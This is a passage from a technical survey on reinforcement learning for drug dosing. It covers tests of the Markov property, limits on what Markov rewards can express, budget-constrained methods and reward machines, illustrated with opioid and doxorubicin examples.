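2. Train a forward learner to predict the next state from the current state and action, and a backward learner to predict the previous state and action from the current ones.
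3. Multiply the forward and backward errors and average the products. Do this for neighbouring steps and also for steps further apart.
4. Repeat the calculation for many random functions of the data (sines and cosines of weighted sums), because history may change the spread of outcomes without changing their average. Keep the largest result.
5. Simulate how large that maximum would be by chance if the state were Markov. Reject the Markov property if the actual value exceeds the simulated threshold.

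Multiplying the errors also protects against a poor model, because only one of the two learners has to be right. Suppose the earlier dose has no effect and everyone's next reading is 130, but the forward learner wrongly predicts 140. Its error is −10 in both groups, the products are −20 and +20, and the average is still zero.

To choose a history length, the researcher first tests a state made of only the latest measurements. If the test rejects that state, the researcher adds the previous step's measurements and action and tests again, stopping at the first length $k$ that the test does not reject. If the test rejects every length up to some large limit, Shi and colleagues conclude that the problem is a POMDP, in which no fixed window of history is enough.

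In a standard puzzle, a tiger is behind one of two doors and an agent listens for it, hearing the correct side 70% of the time. Every extra listen adds some information, so no window of recent steps is complete. In almost all cases, the test rejected windows of up to ten steps in well over half of the simulations, and it did so more often with more data. When the state included the tiger's true position, rejections fell to about the expected rate of false alarms.

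The test assumes that the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. If the reward also depends on earlier history, as with a penalty for passing a lifetime dose, the researcher has to add the reward to the variables that the forward learner predicts. The test also assumes that whoever chose the actions used only the current state. If doctors looked further back when choosing treatments, the test has to rely on the forward learner alone.

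### Six patients with diabetes

In the survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi (2025) applies the test to eight weeks of records from six people with type 1 diabetes, divided into hourly intervals. The state contains average glucose, food intake and exercise over the past hour. The action is one of four levels of insulin, and the reward is zero when glucose is normal and negative otherwise. Shi also applies a later test from *Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which uses neural networks instead of forests.

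Each p-value below is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if $k$ hours of history were enough. The last column shows the estimated return of a policy trained with that much history.

| Hours of history, $k$ | p-value, 2020 test | p-value, 2023 test | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −90.8 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.010 | −57.5 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.030 | −63.8 |
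| 4 | 0.097 | 0.240 | −52.6 |
| 5 | 0.084 | 0.243 | −56.2 |
| 8 | 0.069 | 0.485 | −54.9 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, both tests reject one, two and three hours, and neither rejects any length from four to ten. The procedure therefore chooses four hours, which also has the best estimated return of the ten lengths. The choice depends on the threshold. At 0.01, which the 2020 paper used, the newer test would no longer reject three hours. Shi considers the newer test's p-values more reliable because the older test sometimes gives too many false positives.

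The researchers compared policies by splitting the six patients into two groups of three in all 20 possible ways, training on one group and estimating the return on the other. No patient followed any of these policies, and the estimation method assumes a Markov state. Going from one hour to two improves the estimated return by 33 points, but going from two to four adds only 5, and three hours does worse than two. The survey gives no margins of error. The results are good evidence that one hour is too little, but only weak evidence that four is the right number.

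Ye, Zhu and Zhu (2024), in *Consistent Order Determination of Markov Decision Process*, chose two hours of history, using a later version of the same dataset with 12 patients. They argue that errors accumulate when lengths are tested one after another, and they calculate a single statistic for every length instead. In one simulation with six state variables and a true length of two, the 2020 procedure chose one step in 91% of runs with six patients and four steps in 99% of runs with 12. With three state variables, as in the diabetes data, it chose the correct length in at least 95% of runs, so this flaw probably does not explain the disagreement.

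Both answers are consistent with how long insulin stays active, which is a matter of hours. Neither rules out a slower change such as insulin resistance, since six patients may be too few to reveal it. Failing to reject a state also does not show that the state is complete.

### Two estimates that should agree

Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, look for missing history in an agent's estimates of future reward. They compare Monte Carlo estimation, which averages the total reward over complete runs, with one-step temporal-difference learning, or TD(0), which relies on the estimated value of the next state and so can go wrong if that state omits something relevant. A parameter λ blends the two methods, from λ = 0 for one-step learning to λ = 1 for Monte Carlo. The lambda discrepancy is the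 size of the difference between the values $Q$ that two settings produce:

$$\Lambda = \big\lVert Q^{\lambda_1} - Q^{\lambda_2} \big\rVert$$

In the earlier example of drug A's delayed harm, Monte Carlo gives the correct values of −100 for drug A and 0 for drug B. One-step learning gives −50 for both, so the two methods' estimates differ by 50 for each drug. If the designer includes which drug was taken in the in-between state, both methods give −100 and 0.

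Allen and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is zero in every MDP, and that if any policy produces a discrepancy in a given problem, almost all policies do. But the exceptions can be ordinary policies. In their T-maze, an agent sees a colour at the start, walks down a uniform corridor and turns up or down at the end, and the colour shows which turn earns +1. If the wrong turn earns 0 and there is no discounting, a policy that turns up two-thirds of the time has an average return of 2/3 after one colour and 1/3 after the other, while one-step learning gives 1/2 for both. If the policy instead tosses a fair coin, averaging returns and one-step learning both give 1/2 for each colour, so the discrepancy is zero, even though an agent that remembered the colour could earn 1 every time.

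In a few problems, no policy produces a discrepancy. In one, called Parity Check, the agent sees two colours in a row, and the correct turn depends on whether they match. Neither colour alone helps predict the average reward, so the two estimates always agree. The same could happen with two drugs that matter only in combination, if their gains and losses cancelled exactly. Giving the agent one bit of randomly chosen memory almost always makes the estimates differ, which reveals the missing history.

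The theory also describes estimates that have converged, so a difference during training may be a false alarm. Because both estimates use the same reward, comparing them won't reveal any harm that the reward leaves out.

Even when the data show a discrepancy, adding history may not be the best fix. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) studied a control problem in which a good policy could do without the hidden information, but a standard learner ended up far from that policy. Making the learner look further ahead before relying on its own estimates solved the problem, while giving it a memory of past observations did not.

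### What these tests cannot show

Every test of this kind needs assumptions from outside the data. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved this for continuous measurements such as blood levels. If a test keeps its false-alarm rate at 5% for every distribution in which the history is irrelevant, it detects any real violation at most 5% of the time. Roughly, the distant decimal places of a measurement with unlimited precision could encode yesterday's dose, and no finite dataset can rule that out. The 2020 test avoids this result by assuming that its learners become accurate fast enough as data accumulate. It still misses some violations, as Zhou and colleagues admit of their own version. For example, an earlier dose might raise the next reading in some current states and lower it in others, so that the products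 of the errors cancel.

The records must also contain the harm. Most of the heart failure in the doxorubicin trials appeared after the trials ended, so a dataset that stopped with the last dose could look the same whether or not the drug damaged the heart. The records also can't show the effects of doses that nobody gave. If every patient in them tapered off a drug slowly, the state may pass the test only because nobody stopped at once.

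A rare harmful history may barely change the average prediction error, just as it barely changes the average return. Suppose a history raises the risk of a fatal overdose from 0.1% to 10%, but only one patient in 1,000 has it. Adding it to the state reduces the average squared error of the predictions by less than 1%. In records of 10,000 patients, about ten would have the history, and there is a 35% chance that none of them died. A designer who knows from pharmacology that such a history matters should include it regardless of the test result.

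### When doctors know more than the records

When doctors choose treatments using history that affects the outcome but is missing from the dataset, the records can make the wrong dose look better, as in the pharmacy file example. Statisticians call this confounding.

In this invented example, half of 2,000 patients are tolerant to opioids. Their doctors know which ones, but the dataset records only each patient's dose and whether the patient had a breathing emergency.

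| | Emergencies on high dose | Emergencies on low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerant | 18 of 900 (2%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| No earlier exposure | 6 of 20 (30%) | 49 of 980 (5%) |
| All patients, as the dataset shows them | 24 of 920 (2.6%) | 50 of 1,080 (4.6%) |

The high dose is more dangerous for both groups, but it looks safer overall because doctors gave it almost entirely to tolerant patients. If everyone received it, the rate would be the average of the two groups' risks:

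$$0.5 \times 2\% + 0.5 \times 30\% = 16\%$$

Giving everyone the low dose would lead to emergencies in 3% of patients. The 2.6% is the emergency rate among patients whom doctors chose to give a high dose, but an agent that sets doses itself needs the rate if everyone got the high dose, which is 16%. Bareinboim and colleagues call this the difference between seeing and doing.

A test of the Markov property may not detect missing history. With one decision per patient, as here, there are no earlier steps to test. Even with many visits per patient, the test can miss confounding. Suppose patients sometimes take another opioid before a visit, at random, and tell the doctor, who then gives a lower dose, but the state omits the other opioid. Earlier visits do not help predict the next outcome, so the state passes the test. But low doses look more dangerous than they are, because they go to people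 who already have an opioid in their blood.

A large randomised trial on the same mix of patients would find rates close to 16% and 3%, though it would not show which patients were tolerant. Researchers could also use the trial to check whether doctors have relevant information that the records lack, by asking them what they would prescribe before assigning treatments at random. If patients with the same recorded state and the same assigned treatment fare differently depending on what their doctor recommended, the state omits something that affects the outcome. Laurendeau and colleagues discuss a 630-patient trial of treatments for chronic back pain that recorded opioid use at the start and three months later. It did not record the doctors' recommendations, so its data cannot support this comparison.

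## Can a reward on the current state express harm that builds up?

Suppose a patient needs exactly one dose of a drug over two days, and either day will do. Without a dose they are left in pain, and two doses harm them. Suppose also that the agent state is the same on both days, whatever the agent has done. A short proof shows that no Markov reward can express this task.

Write 1 for a dose and 0 for no dose, and let $V(a_1,a_2)$ be the return from the two days' actions. There is only one visible state, so a Markov reward comes down to one number $r(a)$ for each action:

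$$V(a_1,a_2) = r(a_1) + \gamma\, r(a_2)$$

Adding the returns of the two one-dose histories gives

$$V(1,0)+V(0,1) = (1+\gamma)\,[r(0)+r(1)] = V(1,1)+V(0,0).$$

But the task requires $V(1,0) > V(1,1)$ and $V(0,1) > V(0,0)$, which would make the left side larger than the right, so no choice of $r$ and γ can satisfy both inequalities.

Adding the day number to the state does not help, because the two sums would still be equal even if the reward differed between days. The designer could make "dose on Monday, none on Tuesday" the best schedule, but a patient who missed Monday's dose would then get none at all. Giving the agent a memory does not help either, because the reward here does not depend on yesterday's dose. In Singh and colleagues' every-other-day example it did, so an agent that remembered yesterday's dose could earn more reward.

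The harm of a repeated dose is easy to express once the reward can depend on yesterday's action. With no discounting, a reward of +10 for a first dose, −30 for a second and 0 for no dose gives totals of 10 for one dose, 0 for none and −20 for two.

### Which tasks a Markov reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied the general question for environments with finitely many states and actions. They considered three ways a designer might specify a task:

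- a set of acceptable policies, which the reward must make optimal while making all others worse
- an ordering of policies from better to worse, which their returns must match
- an ordering of trajectories, meaning runs of a fixed length, which their returns must also match

They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one counterexample, which has the same structure as the two-day problem, an agent must choose different actions in two states. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal. Another counterexample is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, when the state contains only the agent's position.

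Abel and colleagues also considered a looser requirement, in which every acceptable policy must score higher than every unacceptable one, but acceptable policies need not score the same. A Markov reward can then express "at most one dose in two days". A penalty of 1 per dose gives totals of 0, −1 and −2 for none, one and two doses. However, giving no doses then scores highest. "Exactly one dose" remains impossible to express, because the proof doesn't depend on acceptable policies having equal scores.

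For a given environment and task, their algorithm either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm works as follows.

1. For each acceptable policy, calculate how often it visits each state on average, counting later visits for less. The policy's return is the sum of these visits multiplied by the unknown rewards.
2. Do the same for every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. These are enough, because a policy that no single change can improve is optimal.
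3. Use linear programming to look for rewards that give all acceptable policies the same return and the others a return at least ε lower, making ε as large as possible.
4. If ε is positive, output the rewards. Otherwise, report that no Markov reward works.

In the two-day problem, with the day number in the state, $V(1,1)$ and $V(0,0)$ must each be at least ε below the return of the one-dose schedules. But $V(1,1) + V(0,0)$ equals $V(1,0) + V(0,1)$, so ε cannot be positive and the algorithm reports failure.

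*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* (2022) suggests using such a failure as a sign that the state is insufficient for the task. Unlike the statistical tests of the Markov property, this check needs no records of harmed patients. But the designer must already know how the environment behaves and which policies are acceptable, and both are often hard to determine in medicine.

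Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, there were some sets that no reward could express, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer could face this problem with patients whose bodies respond differently to the same drug.

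Other ways of specifying objectives can express more. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues compared 17 formalisms by whether each could express every ranking of policies that another could. Reward machines, which add a finite automaton to the state, can express everything Markov rewards can and more. Temporal logic can express some rankings that reward machines cannot, but a formula is only true or false of a given history, so it cannot rank three fixed courses of treatment with certain outcomes as harmless, harmful and fatal. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms is practical to optimise in general. Their comparison covers only policies that act on the current state, although they say many of the results also hold for policies that use history.

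### Combining objectives with different discounts

A reward may need history even when each of its parts is Markov. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) describes an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

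| Plan | Combined value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again and ends up with the worst plan in the table. An agent could put off a taper in the same way if it applied a high discount rate to today's comfort and a low one to the long-term benefits of stopping.

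Pitis proves that this problem is general. When objectives can have different discount factors, no Markov way of combining them satisfies certain conditions. The main ones are that the agent's preferences follow expected utility, that its plans for tomorrow match what it will want tomorrow, and that it is indifferent between options that are equally good under every objective.

The repair adds one number to the state for each objective, its current weight. Each step multiplies this weight by the objective's own discount factor divided by the overall one. With an overall factor of 0.9, the weight of play falls from 1 to 0.56 after a day, while the weight of work stays at 1. Play is then worth 0.28 and work 0.30, so the agent starts working as planned. The drawback, which Pitis discusses at length, is that the agent follows the first day's preferences on every later day, even if the person's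 preferences have since changed.

### A penalty that follows the doxorubicin curve

Suppose doxorubicin is given in doses of 50 mg/m², and let $H(D)$ be the risk of heart failure by the time the total dose reaches $D$, estimated from the figures in Swain and colleagues.

| Total dose (mg/m²) | Estimated risk, $H(D)$ | Added since the row above (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4.7% | 4.7, over eight doses |
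| 450 | 7.9% | 3.2 |
| 500 | 15.7% | 7.8 |
| 550 | 26.0% | 10.3 |

The eleventh dose adds more than twice as much risk as the first eight together. A fixed penalty of 26.0/11, or about 2.4 points, per dose matches the overall risk at 550 mg/m². But the penalty for the first eight doses totals 19 points, four times the risk they add, and the penalty for the eleventh is less than a quarter of the risk it adds.

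The shape of the curve affects when the agent stops. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each dose does as much good as avoiding 5 points of risk. With a fixed penalty below 5, the agent never has a reason to stop, and with one above 5 it never starts. If the state includes the total so far, the designer can instead charge for the risk that each dose $a$ adds:

$$\text{penalty} = H(D+a) - H(D)$$

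The agent now gives nine doses and stops at 450 mg/m², because the next dose would cost 7.8 points. Over a whole course of treatment, the intermediate terms cancel and the penalties add up to

$$H(D_{\text{final}}) - H(D_{\text{start}}),$$

which is exactly the risk that the course added. Someone who arrives with earlier exposure is charged only for the new risk, but at the steeper part of the curve.

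The 10.3 points for the eleventh dose are a share of all patients who began treatment. A designer can instead set the penalty to the 12.2% risk for a patient who has reached 500 mg/m² without heart failure, if the agent can see heart failure when it happens and stops treatment. The penalty would then apply only to the 84.3% of patients still free of heart failure, and 12.2% of 84.3% is again 10.3%.

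Copying the estimated curve into a reward would be a mistake at high cumulative doses. The curve is flat from 650 to 800 mg/m², where few patients remained, so an agent that had reached 650 would receive no added penalty for the next three doses.

The same method works for many other kinds of harm. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) converts problems whose objectives are not simple sums of rewards into ordinary MDPs by adding a summary of past rewards to the state. For every objective in the paper, a small summary of constant size is enough. For example, to penalise the highest blood level a patient ever reaches, we need to add only the highest level so far to the state.

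A running total can also be the only memory a policy needs. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves this for MDPs whose objective depends on the total reward. A policy that uses only the time step, the state and the total so far can produce the same distribution of states and totals as any policy that uses the full history. The result requires the original state to be Markov, so it would not apply to a patient whose tolerance is missing from the state.

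### What discounting does to the sum

If the agent discounts the penalties, they no longer add up to the final risk. With γ = 0.9 per dose, the total penalty for eleven doses in a row is about 10.5 points instead of 26.0. Delay also makes a dose look safer. Discounted to the start of treatment, the penalty for the eleventh dose is 3.6 points if it comes on schedule and 1.3 if it comes ten steps later, although $H$ gives the same risk for both.

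Changing the penalty slightly makes the terms cancel again:

$$\text{penalty} = \gamma H(D+a) - H(D)$$

This is a case of potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The discounted penalties over $T$ steps now add up to $\gamma^T H(D_{\text{final}}) - H(D_{\text{start}})$. If treatment always lasts eleven steps, the final risk counts, but at only 31% of its full value.

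If the task has no fixed end, the penalty no longer deters the agent at all. At a total of 500 mg/m², another dose incurs a penalty of 0.9 × 26.0 − 15.7 = 7.7 points. On every later step without a dose, the penalty is 0.9 × 26.0 − 26.0 = −2.6, so the agent gains 2.6 points. These later gains have a discounted value of 23.4 points, which leaves the agent with a net gain of 15.7. If it never gives the dose, it receives smaller gains that are also worth 15.7 in total, so the formula gives it no reason to prefer either choice.

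Reward shaping is meant to leave the optimal policy unchanged. Abel and colleagues note that this was the goal of Ng and his coauthors. Shaping can help an agent learn faster, but it cannot add a harm that the original reward left out.

If a course of treatment has a definite end, the simplest solution is not to discount. A designer who wants to discount benefits but not harm can divide the original penalty by $\gamma^t$, but the state must then include the step number $t$. Whether heart failure in ten years should count for less than heart failure now is an ethical question, and choosing $\gamma$ to make training stable is a poor way to answer it.

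### Limits on the average and limits for each patient

Designers often prefer a limit to a penalty. In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping the expected total of a second quantity within a limit. Suppose that quantity is the doxorubicin dose and the limit is an average of 400 mg/m² per patient. Giving every patient 400 mg/m² satisfies the limit, with a 4.7% risk of heart failure. Giving two of every three patients 300 mg/m² and the third 600 mg/m² also satisfies it, but the third patient's risk is then 32.4% and the average risk rises to 11.9%. A limit on average risk would prevent that increase, but the agent could still concentrate the risk in a few patients.

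The usual way to solve a constrained MDP is to subtract λ times the cost from the reward and adjust λ until the average cost meets the limit. At any given λ, every milligram carries the same penalty, so this method has the same problems as a fixed penalty per dose.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that constraints on averages can also make preferences violate standard axioms of rational choice. A dosing version of the paper's example uses the same limit of 400 and assumes that higher doses treat the cancer better. Giving everyone 600 breaks the limit, so giving everyone 400 is preferable. Suppose instead that half the patients will receive 200 whatever happens. Giving the other half 600 then brings the average to 400, so 600 becomes preferable to 400 for them, although nothing about those patients has changed.

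Adding history to the state does not always make a goal expressible as a reward. Subramani and colleagues consider the goal of making an outcome happen with at least a certain probability, with no preference among probabilities above that. They prove that scoring each complete history and averaging the scores cannot always express this goal. A rule that at most 5% of patients may develop heart failure has this form, because it limits the rate across the whole group of patients.

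If the limit is meant to protect each patient, the agent can carry the remaining budget in its state. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) starts a variable $z$ at the full budget and subtracts each step's cost. (The general version also allows discounted costs.) The agent receives the ordinary reward until $z$ falls below zero, and a large penalty at every step after that. With a budget of 450 mg/m², nine doses of 50 mg/m² are allowed and a tenth triggers the penalty. If the penalty is infinite and some policy avoids it, the best policy stays within the budget with probability one. The penalty has to be finite in practice, so the guarantee is only approximate.

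Sootla and colleagues tested the budget method on simulated pendulums and robots. In one task, an agent balanced a double pendulum while limiting a safety cost. Two standard methods met the limit on average, but their costs varied widely because they favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The budget method had the best overall results. In a more complex robot task, it still exceeded the budget in a few runs.

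In the double-pendulum task, removing $z$ from the state while keeping the penalty made the agent overcautious. It left much of its budget unused and did worse at the task. The same change made little difference in a simpler pendulum task, because every run started from nearly the same position and used up its budget at a similar rate. Patients with different treatment histories are more like the double-pendulum case. The method also suits them because an agent trained with randomly chosen budgets could work with a range of budgets, and a new patient's earlier doses would reduce the starting value of $z$.

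Once a patient is past the limit, $z$ is negative and the penalty is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to avoid giving more. The method also treats every dose within the limit as equally safe. Subtracting $H(D+a) - H(D)$ from the reward as well would address both problems without another variable, because $z$ is the limit minus $D$. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent violations during training, so an agent would have to learn in a simulator or from records before it treated anyone.

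### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward. The two-day proof does not refute this, because the hypothesis does not require the reward to depend only on the agent's current state.

Bowling and colleagues worked out what the hypothesis requires. If a designer's preferences between histories satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility, there is a utility $u(h)$ for each history $h$. The reward for each step can then be the resulting change in utility, and these changes add up to the utility of the whole history. The running-total penalty works the same way, with $-H(D)$ as the utility. In general, though, calculating such a reward can require the entire history.

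A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom. Suppose a step $t$ comes before either of two futures, $A$ and $B$. The axiom requires that

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)],$$

where $\gamma(t)$ is between 0 and 1 and may depend on the step. An earlier event can therefore weaken a preference between two futures but never reverse it. The two-day task violates this, because a dose today is better than none if the patient had none yesterday, and worse if they had one.

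Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that yesterday's dose belongs in the state, and that the task satisfies the axiom once it is included. They are right, and the same reply works for doxorubicin. For limits on averages, they can say that a rational designer should not have a goal that breaks the axioms. That is more debatable, since hospitals and regulators do set targets for groups of patients. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits the hypothesis with inspiring much of the field's best work, but points out that it excludes goals whose values cannot be compared. A designer who accepts the hypothesis has to put pain relief and heart damage on a single scale.

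Any information added to the state for the reward must also be available to the agent. Bowling and colleagues allow for a designer who sees more than the agent and uses that information to set the agent's rewards. Those rewards could be right for every dose, but an agent without the pharmacy file still could not tell the two opioid patients apart.

The hypothesis does not specify which variables to add, and for doxorubicin the total dose is probably not enough. In Swain and colleagues' trials, patients over 65 had about 2.25 times the hazard of heart failure of younger ones (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 4.86), so a single curve $H(D)$ would penalize doses too little for older patients and too much for younger ones. Earlier chest radiation may matter too. Ten of the 32 patients with heart failure had received it, but Swain and colleagues lacked reliable radiation records for the patients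 who stayed well, so they could not tell whether it raised the risk.

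## How does a reward machine record the history a reward needs?

A reward that depends on yesterday's dose can express the task of giving exactly one dose in two days, which no Markov reward can. A reward machine generalises this idea. It is a finite-state automaton, which has a fixed list of states and moves between them as events occur. The reward it issues for an event depends on its current state.

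A running total works well for tracking harm that adds up. A reward machine is better suited to rules about sequences of events, such as a rule against stopping a drug abruptly after several days of high doses.

### From formulas to machines

In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) pointed out that designers often find it hard to work out by hand which parts of the history the state needs. They let the designer attach values to formulas of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and an algorithm then built an equivalent MDP. Later researchers often turned such a formula into an automaton, gave a reward when the automaton reached an accepting state, and trained the agent on the environment's state combined with the automaton's state.

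Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced reward machines at a conference in 2018 and revised the definition in *Reward Machines* (2020), which a journal published in 2022. Designers could now write the automaton directly and assign different rewards at different stages of a task. The team argued that somebody has to program the reward function anyway, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent.

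The simplest kind of reward machine consists of

- a finite set $U$ of machine states
- an initial state $u_0$
- a transition function $\delta_u$, which gives the next machine state
- a reward function $\delta_r$, which gives the reward.

Some machines also have terminal states, which end the task. The machine does not read raw observations. A labelling function $L$ first turns each step into a set $\sigma$ of events that have just occurred, such as "picked up coffee" or "reached the office". Each step then works as follows:

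$$\sigma_t = L(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad r_t = \delta_r(u_t, \sigma_t), \qquad u_{t+1} = \delta_u(u_t, \sigma_t).$$

In the paper's running example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office. The robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the office if the machine is in the state that means "has coffee", and 0 otherwise. In the more general definition, $\delta_r$ returns a reward function instead of a number, so the reward can also depend on details such as how much force a robot uses.

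Substituting the first equation into the second gives $r_t = \delta_r(u_t, L(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}))$. The reward depends only on the current pair $(s_t, u_t)$, the action and the next environment state, so it is Markov once the state includes $u$. The same substitution shows that the next machine state doesn't depend on earlier history either. If the next environment state also depends only on $s_t$ and $a_t$, which is often not the case with drugs, then the pair has the Markov property and any standard learning method will work.

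### A machine for stopping a drug

The next reward machine penalises an abrupt stop after three high-dose days in a row. The threshold and the penalty are invented. Each day the labelling function outputs H for a high dose, L for a low dose or N for none. The cells show the next machine state, and only the marked transition has a penalty.

| Machine state | After H | After L | After N |
|---|---|---|---|
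| Start | One high | Start | Start |
| One high | Two high | Start | Start |
| Two high | Dependent | Start | Start |
| Dependent | Dependent | Tapering | Start, at a cost of 20 |
| Tapering | Dependent | Tapering | Start |

Three sequences of doses show how it works.

| Events | Machine states after each event | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| HHHN | One high, Two high, Dependent, Start | 20 |
| HHHLN | One high, Two high, Dependent, Tapering, Start | 0 |
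| HNHNH | One high, Start, One high, Start, One high | 0 |

All three sequences contain three high doses, so a count of high doses could not tell them apart. The first two also end with the same action, giving nothing, but the penalty is 20 in one case and 0 in the other. An agent that can see the machine state will learn to give a low dose before stopping.

The machine's rule has gaps, which we can measure with the adaptation model used earlier for tolerance and withdrawal. Suppose a high dose produces a drug level of 10, a low dose produces a level of 5, and the difference between the drug level and the body's adaptation $M$ halves every week. After three high days $M$ is 2.6, so stopping has an effect of −2.6 and the machine gives a penalty of 20. A patient who has followed the pattern HHL for months gets no penalty for stopping, because they have never had three high days in a row, but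 their $M$ is about 8.2 and stopping has an effect of −8.2. The machine also counts a single low day as a taper, even though one low day after months of high doses only lowers $M$ from 10 to 9.5. An agent that gains from each high dose would have a reason to find these gaps.

More states would close some of these gaps, but a machine that distinguished every pattern of H, L and N over the past 14 days would need 3¹⁴ states, or about 4.8 million. By contrast, a single decaying total of past drug levels tracks $M$ exactly in this model. Reward machines suit rules with a few distinct stages better than gradual changes in the body.

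The machine begins at Start for every patient, even one who took high doses for a month before admission, so it gives no penalty for that patient's first day without the drug. A designer who has the pharmacy file can correct this by running the machine over the earlier doses before treatment begins. Without a record of those doses, the machine will still start in the wrong state for such patients.

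### One experience, many updates

The simplest way to train an agent with a reward machine is to treat the pair $(s,u)$ as the state and learn a value $Q(s,u,a)$ for each action. The agent has to see $u$ as well as receive the rewards. Otherwise it faces the aliasing problem again, since giving nothing brings a penalty of 20 on some days and 0 on others that look the same.

Toro Icarte and colleagues use a method called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) to learn more from each step. After a real step from $s$ to $s'$, CRM computes what the reward and next machine state would have been from every machine state, and makes an update for each. If a patient takes nothing on a day when the drug-stopping machine is at Start, CRM makes five updates. Four have a reward of 0, and the fifth, for taking nothing in the Dependent state, has a reward of −20. The agent can therefore learn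 about the penalty for abrupt stopping without abruptly stopping anyone's treatment.

The team tested CRM on a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints. Its task was to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps, and the reward machine gave a reward of 1,000 for each lap. Over 20 runs, agents trained with CRM averaged 9 laps by the end of training. A hierarchical method, which learned a separate policy for each move between machine states, averaged about 6. Its agents ran at full speed until they reached each point and overshot, while the CRM agents learned to slow down before turning. A standard learner called DDPG did no better than random behaviour after 30 million steps. DDPG also had the machine state as an input, so the experiment measures the benefit of sharing experience between machine states, not the benefit of memory.

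Sharing helps most when an agent working on one stage of a task often completes another stage by accident. In a second task, the robot had to run past a series of markers and received a reward only at the last one. The hierarchical method did best, reaching the end in under 90 steps. Some CRM runs got there in 120, but CRM's performance was unreliable. CRM also takes more computation, because it makes one update per machine state. On the hardest of the small office tasks, training took about 12 seconds with CRM and 2.5 without it.

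Q-learning with CRM still converges to an optimal policy, but the proof assumes that the next environment state has the same probabilities whatever state the machine is in. Drugs can easily break that assumption. A patient who was never dependent will probably feel well the day after taking nothing. If the algorithm copies that day into the Dependent state, the agent wrongly learns that a dependent patient also feels well after stopping. The penalty of 20 is still right, because it comes from the machine, but the agent's prediction of the patient's symptoms is wrong.

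Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Machines*, describe this bias in partially observable tasks and partly correct it. They copy an experience to another machine state only if the same event also follows that state somewhere in the data. This removes experiences that are impossible in the other state, but not ones that are much less likely there.

### When the reward is right and the memory is not

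The same paper shows that a machine can predict every reward correctly without helping the agent earn one. In its example, an agent moves between three rooms joined by a hallway and sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in one room makes a cookie appear at random in one of the other two, and eating the cookie gives a reward of 1. A machine with a single state can predict every reward from whether the agent eats a cookie, but it doesn't help the agent find the cookie. A four-state machine records whether there is no cookie, a cookie in an unknown room, a cookie in the green room or a cookie in the blue room. After finding no cookie in the green room, an agent with this machine goes straight to the blue one.

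Toro Icarte and colleagues call a machine perfect if its state $u_t$, together with the current observation and action, predicts the next observation and the reward as well as the full history $H_t$ does:

$$\mathbb{P}(O_{t+1}, R_t \mid H_t, A_t) = \mathbb{P}(O_{t+1}, R_t \mid u_t, O_t, A_t).$$

This is close to Sinha and Mahajan's pair of conditions for an agent state, and it also means the agent loses nothing by ignoring the rest of the history. A perfect machine exists whenever the agent can reach only finitely many belief states. The agent's belief about a continuous quantity such as tolerance can usually take infinitely many forms, so for many drugs a finite machine can only approximate a perfect one.

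The drug-stopping machine is not perfect in this sense. Its Dependent state covers both a patient who has had three high doses and one who has had a hundred. The machine penalizes both correctly under the designer's rule, but the second patient is probably more tolerant, so the next dose will relieve less of their pain. The agent needs more history to predict that difference than the machine needs to compute the reward.

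Recurrent networks have a related problem, because they learn what to remember partly from the reward. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026), agents had to find an invisible path by trial and error, returning to the start after each wrong step. With a reward only for finishing, an agent using a memory network called RetNet succeeded 16% of the time. A reward for each step of progress raised this to 75%, while an equally frequent reward for stepping back onto familiar tiles lowered it to 7%. For a dosing agent, this suggests that more frequent feedback won't necessarily teach a network to remember past doses, and that the feedback has to depend on those doses.

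### Learning the machine from data

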